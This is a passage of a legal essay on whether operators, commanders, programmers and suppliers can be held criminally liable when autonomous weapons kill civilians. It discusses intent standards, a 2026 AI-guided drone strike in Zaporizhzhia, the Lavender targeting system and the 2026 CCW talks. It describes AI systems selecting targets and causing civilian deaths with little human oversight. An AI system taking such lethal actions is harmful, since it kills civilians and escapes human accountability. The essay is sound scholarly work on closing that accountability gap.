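Chengeta (2016), in *Accountability Gap*, also argues against direct criminal liability for operators and commanders. Writers who take this position hold that such liability requires intent or recklessness, as well as a direct causal link between the person's action and the outcome. Lowering the mental standard would leave the causal requirement in place. The causal objection is not very convincing for an operator, who launches the drone so that it will choose a target, but it is stronger for a programmer.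 The legal scholar Paola Gaeta has raised a related doubt about whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the user's act. If it does not, the user's state of mind hardly matters.

### Bo on attacks against civilians

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo (2021) examines a single war crime, attacking civilians, and asks whether a person can commit it by taking a risk. Human Rights Watch did not address this question.

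The Rome Statute defines the crime as "intentionally directing attacks" against the civilian population or against individual civilians not taking a direct part in the fighting. The attack itself is the crime, even if nobody dies. The Statute has no general crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that is not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military target. A prosecutor charging someone over an unreliable weapon may therefore have to present the strike as an attack on civilians. The International Criminal Court's 2008 decision in Katanga required direct intent for this crime. The soldier with the drone was aiming at trucks, so on that reading he did not attack civilians.

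An older version of the crime, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, uses the word "wilfully". In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. They followed the Red Cross commentary and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence, and that an indiscriminate attack may qualify as an attack on civilians. Under that approach, a gunner who shells a neighbourhood without caring who is there can be guilty, even if he hopes to hit soldiers.

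Bo argues, roughly, that when AI helps to select targets, hitting civilians may be one of several possible outcomes of an attack, and that a person who knows and accepts this has done something criminal. A rule that requires direct intent does not cover that person, who would rather hit the lawful target. Bo therefore favours an interpretation that includes dolus eventualis and recklessness, which would better reflect the wrong.

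This is a good account of what the crime should cover, but the Statute's wording is an obstacle. The Statute uses "intentionally" where the protocol uses "wilfully", and a court could easily treat the change as deliberate. The Galić judgment does not bind the International Criminal Court. The argument is more likely to succeed in national courts, or with governments willing to amend the Statute. In *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Seixas-Nunes (2022) favours amending it to add dolus eventualis for some accidents. This would avoid the problem of interpretation, but an amendment to Article 30 takes effect only after seven-eighths of the member states have ratified it.

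There is also a moral objection. In *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), which Crootof cites, Jens David Ohlin sees a tension in treating a reckless person as no less culpable than one who acted with direct intent. Someone who bombs a market to kill the shoppers would be guilty of the same crime as someone who bombs a truck and risks killing the shoppers. Ohlin suggests graded offences, much as national laws separate murder from manslaughter. His objection counts more against recklessness than against dolus eventualis, because a reckless person may sincerely have believed that nobody would be hurt. Because he objects to giving both bombers the same label, a lesser war crime of reckless attack would largely meet his objection.

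### Why a lower standard may still fail

Bo then limits her proposal, finding that even dolus eventualis would not be enough to convict in most situations where people and machines work together. The machine changes the conditions in which people think and decide, which affects particular components of the mental standards.

To be reckless, the soldier must first be aware of the risk, and he may not be if his screen shows "truck" and nobody has told him about handcarts. He must also recognise that the risk is substantial. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that testers calculate accuracy from a sample of data, which may not show how the system will perform in new circumstances. The risk must also be unjustified, and if his superiors say that the drone makes fewer mistakes than a human gunner, he may think that launching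 it is the careful choice. Dolus eventualis is even harder to show if he trusts the machine.

Speed makes these problems worse. Bo quotes a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark people as targets. One source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. A human still approved each strike, but had little time to notice reasons for doubt.

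Bo's conclusion is persuasive for a poorly informed operator, but less so for the people above him. Whoever decides that 20 seconds is enough may have had months to read the test results, and can be reckless even if the operator is not. If liability depends on awareness, an army also has an incentive to tell its operators little, because that protects them. Article 28 was meant to stop commanders from benefiting from ignorance, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and an operator who knew nothing of the danger probably has not.

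An operator may learn of the danger only after launch. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on an international law blog, gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack a tank that instead targets a bus full of civilians. The operator fails to suspend the attack. If he never noticed the danger, he does not meet even the recklessness standard. If he foresaw it and let the attack continue, his liability depends on whether accepting a risk is enough. If he watches the weapon lock on to the bus and does not press the abort button, he knows what will happen in the ordinary course of events, which meets even the strict test in Article 30. His liability then depends on whether the law punishes him for failing to act, and the post identifies such failures as one of the gaps in the law of war crimes. Bo expects them to become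 more important as people supervise attacks instead of carrying them out.

### Heller and Bo on human mistakes

Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, often without committing a crime. In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. A soldier who fires at a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank is not a war criminal if he is wrong. Nor is one who launches a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, as long as he did not suspect it might. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do, partly because they lack emotions such as fear and anger.

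Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly. Militaries keep much of the relevant information secret, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed on what error rate is tolerable. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the machine's output influences the people who approve the strikes. But without better data, critics of autonomous weapons also cannot show that machines would leave a larger gap.

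Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed at intended harm and to governments with little will to address unintended harm. She may well be right, but this does not answer Heller's narrower question of whether machines widen the gap.

The answer depends on the mental standard. Suppose a soldier fires at a vehicle that he thinks may well be a civilian bus. Under the International Criminal Court's current approach, he would probably escape conviction, as would an operator whose drone attacked the same bus in error. Replacing the soldier with the drone therefore changes little. If recklessness were enough, the soldier would be guilty, but the operator would be guilty only if he had been reckless in launching the drone or failing to stop it. A lower standard would lead to more convictions in both kinds of case, but it would also widen the difference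 between them.

When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She warns that courts could misplace responsibility on military operators, just as people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A recklessness standard could increase that danger, because it is easier to prove that one operator pressed a button than to trace what a programmer or a procurement officer knew years earlier.

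## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026: operator, commander and programmer

A strike on 6 July 2026 could lead to a first trial. A small Russian drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human was guiding it. Kramer (2026) set out their account that August in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

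### What investigators found and what they inferred

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular gas station and pick its own target there by camera. The target was most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained the drone to recognise. According to the article, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there.

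The physical evidence is fairly strong. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two recovered drones, each containing a small Nvidia computer, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

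The lack of a radio link suggests that there was no pilot, but it does not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no link either. To show that it did, the investigators relied on the computer's unencrypted memory. Ukrainian officials say it held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack, including propane tanks. This account comes from one side in the war, but if it is accurate, the drone was an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the gas station.

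The drone hit a wall, which can also happen with a missile aimed at fixed coordinates, and nothing suggests that it misidentified a person as a propane tank. Criminal liability therefore depends more on what those involved knew about the drone's ability to fly through a city than on what they knew about its ability to tell propane tanks from people.

### Was the gas station a lawful target?

Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A gas station that fuels army trucks may qualify, but one that serves only local motorists does not. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Nobody has established why Russia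 chose these targets.

If the station was civilian, the strike could be charged under the Rome Statute as "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects". Whoever picked the station meant to attack it, which is direct intent, so the prosecution would not need dolus eventualis or recklessness. It would not matter that the drone missed, or how its software behaved in the last seconds, because the attack itself is the crime. In 2024, International Criminal Court judges issued arrest warrants that included this charge for four senior Russian figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

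Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A charge of attacking a civilian object does not require proof that anyone intended the deaths. The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the station was civilian, using the target file, the order and any intelligence about who refuelled there. An officer who sincerely believed that army trucks refuelled there would have a defence, and an operator who received only coordinates might have one too.

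This crime concerns the gas station rather than the people, so a conviction for killing them would require a further mental state. If the station was open, a direct hit on full propane tanks might have been practically certain to kill someone at the pumps. But these three people died because the drone did not reach the tanks.

### If the target was lawful

If Ukrainian army trucks did refuel there, civilian deaths would not be criminal in themselves. The most obvious charge at the International Criminal Court would then be launching a disproportionate attack, which means attacking "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the expected harm was not excessive and the attackers took proper precautions, there was probably no crime, whatever anyone's state of mind.

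The table is therefore based on the assumption that the fuel was worth little and the route passed crowded buildings. It shows what each person would have had to know and accept under the general standards.

| | Direct intent | Dolus eventualis | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Wanted bystanders dead, or knew the drone could not clear the buildings on its route | Knew it sometimes hit buildings, and was reconciled to deaths | Knew of a substantial, unjustified risk but trusted this drone to get through |
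| **Commander** | Ordered the launch to kill civilians, or knew from earlier flights that it would | Knew of earlier crashes and accepted more as the price of the attack | Knew of the crashes and launched without good reason, believing the next flight would go well |
| **Programmer** | Built the drone to kill civilians, or knew it would when flown over a city | Knew it was bad at avoiding walls, released it for use in cities and accepted the deaths | Knew the same and released it without good reason, trusting that nobody would be hurt |

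The operator could not call the drone back, so only his state of mind up to the launch counts. Useful evidence would include his training, his messages, the logs of earlier flights and whether he could have chosen a safer route. Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that operators may escape liability because nobody can check what a drone without a link detected or targeted. This makes the strike harder to reconstruct, but a prosecutor can show what an operator knew before launch without knowing what the camera recorded afterwards. The greater difficulty is that someone who loads a file and launches a drone may know very little about it.

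A commander is likely to have known more. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so there could have been up to two months of results. But a drone without a radio link sends back no video. Unless the Russians used another drone to watch, or followed Ukrainian news reports, they may not have known where the earlier ones came down.

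These flights were tests, which helps the prosecution in two ways. People test a weapon because they are unsure how it will perform, so a commander who tests one over a city cannot easily claim he was confident that it would cross safely. And if the main purpose was to collect data, he could have collected much of it on an empty range, which makes the risk harder to justify. His best answer would be that he doubted only whether the drone would find the tanks, and had good evidence that it could fly safely.

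Coco discusses a similar case, in which a general knows that an autonomous weapon has already mistaken civilians for fighters but dismisses the concerns under pressure for results, and the weapon then destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if the court followed the Yugoslavia tribunal and accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. The prosecution's case against the Zaporizhzhia commander would be weaker, because his drone crashed on the way to a target assumed here to be lawful, rather than attacking anyone by mistake.

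The best evidence about the programmer may be the training records. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Such simulations usually produce logs, which might show how often the drone flew into walls. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests that programmers could plead that they did not fully understand their own system and could not foresee certain failures. This is a good defence to a freak error, but it is weak if the logs show a crash in every tenth simulated street. But a programmer who built the drone for open country and warned the army not to fly it in cities should be safe from liability.

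### Colonel Klein and the Kunduz airstrike

German prosecutors have dealt with the case of a commander who was unsure whom he was about to kill. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded German troops near Kunduz in Afghanistan, had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank, and villagers had come to collect fuel. Germany later made payments over about ninety deaths.

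Klein could not tell villagers from fighters in the aerial video, and an informant insisted that only insurgents were there. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd first as a warning, but he declined. Federal prosecutors accepted that he believed no civilians were present and closed the investigation in April 2010.

They also relied on Germany's war crimes code. The code generally applies ordinary German rules on intent, so dolus eventualis is usually enough. For disproportionate attacks, however, section 11 requires the attacker to expect the excessive civilian harm "as certain". Klein would therefore have escaped conviction on this charge even if he had suspected that villagers were there and accepted that he might kill them.

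Disproportionate attack would remain hard to prove even if a change to Article 30 of the Rome Statute made dolus eventualis the default standard, because the crime has its own requirement of knowledge. The change would matter more for charges such as wilful killing.

Klein was mistaken about who was at the tankers, whereas anyone sending a drone into a large city like Zaporizhzhia knows that civilians are there. A Russian commander therefore could not rely on Klein's defence and would have to say that he trusted the machine.

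### The International Criminal Court and Ukraine's courts

Both the International Criminal Court and Ukrainian courts could hear the case. Ukraine has been a member of the ICC since January 2025, and the court can try crimes committed on Ukrainian territory by citizens of non-member states such as Russia. Unlike Ukrainian courts, however, it cannot try defendants in their absence. To convict a defendant over a death they did not want, it would also ordinarily require that they were virtually certain the death would occur.

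Ukrainian law also has a lower standard of intent, which is essentially dolus eventualis. Under Article 24 of the Criminal Code, a person has "indirect intent" if they foresee harmful consequences and do not want them but consciously accept that they may occur. Article 25 covers a person who foresaw the harm but "carelessly expected to avoid" it, as translated on *Recklessness*, a page in the University of Nottingham's database of national criminal laws. The translation calls this a type of recklessness, but it corresponds to conscious negligence in German law. An operator who knew the risk but trusted the drone would therefore not have intended the deaths.

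Article 438 of Ukraine's Criminal Code punishes violations of the laws and customs of war, with a possible life sentence if they involve an intentional killing. Indirect intent is enough for an intentional killing, so an officer who accepted that people in the nearby buildings might die could face the more serious charge.

The prosecutor would first have to prove a violation, because soldiers are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war. The 1977 protocol forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm, but treats it as a grave breach only if the attacker knew it would cause such harm. Article 438 also covers violations that are not grave breaches. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the attack violated the protocol even if it was not a grave breach, and that indirect intent makes the resulting deaths intentional. The defence would reply that this lets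 Ukraine punish as a war crime conduct that the protocol deliberately left off its list of grave breaches. Ukraine might hesitate to press the prosecutor's argument, since its own forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their targets independently.

### A campaign of many launches

The analysis so far concerns a single launch, but the drones came in waves, and the risk accumulates with each launch. At the same invented rate of 2% per launch as for the truck-hunting drone, the chance of at least one strike on civilians is about 64% over 50 independent launches. Over 500 launches it exceeds 99.99%, and the commander should expect about ten such strikes. This raises the question of whether a commander who approves all 500 at once knows that civilians will die or is only reckless about each strike.

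The wording of Article 30 offers some support for calling the commander's state of mind knowledge. A commander who has seen the figures is surely aware that civilian deaths will occur "in the ordinary course of events". He does not know which launch will cause them, but a terrorist who leaves a bomb at a station does not know who his victims will be either.

Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable than individualised knowledge. Someone with statistical knowledge knows that an activity will eventually harm somebody, while someone with individualised knowledge knows that a particular act will harm a particular person or small group. A company that digs enough tunnels can be nearly certain that a worker will die, but we do not normally call it a killer if it took proper care. If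 adding up the risks of many acts were enough for culpability, a large delivery company would count as knowingly killing people every year.

This argument is persuasive for lawful and useful activities, but less so when each launch is unjustified, because the commander then has no worthwhile purpose to set against the deaths. Even so, the Statute's text supports Simons on the charge of disproportionate attack, since the accused must know that "such attack" will cause excessive harm. Unless a court treats the whole campaign as one attack, a commander who is nearly certain of causing such harm across 500 launches is only reckless about each one.

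A prosecutor could reply that the Statute measures harm against the "overall" military advantage, so if the defence may count benefits from the wider campaign, it seems fair to count the deaths from it too. But that would also mean counting the successful strikes, and the harm from ten strikes on civilians would have to be clearly excessive compared with everything the other 490 launches achieved. Adding the launches together makes the deaths more certain, but does not increase the harm relative to the military advantage.

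The assumption that launches are independent also matters a great deal, because drones that run the same software tend to share the same faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that would make it strike civilians in 20% of launches, and that it is otherwise safe. The average risk per launch is still 2%, but the chance of any civilian strike can never exceed 10%, even after 500 launches. The commander therefore does not know at the outset that civilians will die. But if he hears that several of the first twenty drones hit civilians, he has good reason to think the flaw is real and that each later launch carries a risk of about 20%. For most real weapons, what the commander learned during the launches is likely to be better evidence than a calculation made before the first one.

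### Accomplices: programmers and suppliers

A programmer who did not commit the crime may still have helped someone commit it. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who aids a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Coco notes that help can count even if given long before the crime and far from it. But the provision seems to require that the programmer mean to help, not just know that the software will help someone commit a crime. Such knowledge is enough under customary international law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it.

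Article 25(3)(d) covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The court convicted Germain Katanga on the basis of that knowledge in 2014, largely because he had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. A programmer who trained a drone to find the propane tanks at gas stations, knowing that the army meant to attack civilian stations, might be liable in the same way. Rethinking SLIC, an international law blog, cautions that the judges treat this provision as covering only contributions that the rest of Article 25(3) does not, and criticises prosecutors for presenting the provision as especially effective against accomplices to cyber-enabled crimes.

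Coco points out that both provisions, like command responsibility, require a crime committed by a human being. The programmer's liability therefore also depends on the status of the gas station. If it was a civilian object and someone knowingly ordered the attack, that person committed a crime in which the programmer could be complicit. The programmer cannot be an accomplice if the station was a lawful target and the deaths were an accident, because then no one committed a crime.

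Nvidia is much further from liability. It told the Times that its small computer is a consumer product for students, developers and startups, and that resellers offer it widely but Nvidia does not sell it in Russia. The company now has reason to know that some of these computers end up in Russian weapons. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one, made in March 2025, in a cruise missile. But this general awareness does not amount to having the purpose of helping an attack on a gas station, or to knowing that a particular group intends one. A smuggler who supplies a drone factory is closer to liability, but he too must know that his customers intend to commit crimes, not just to fight a war.

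### The Geneva conference

Governments had a chance to start work on clearer rules in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, an expert group had spent three years under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Early in the conference, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

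Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

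States now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any one of them can block the result. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding or what it will forbid. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Answering those questions about weapons would not settle what mental state is required for liability.

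The experts' drafts address responsibility mainly as a principle. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a paragraph stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. This rules out blaming the drone, but it does not identify who is responsible or what that person must have known. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) focused its comments on the July draft on the definition of these weapons and the prohibitions on their use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the latest report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

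Negotiators could go further on autonomous weapons by copying a clause from the same convention's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996. The clause requires states to punish people who break the protocol's rules and "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". Negotiators would need to define "wilfully", or courts would face the old dispute over whether it includes people who knowingly took a risk.
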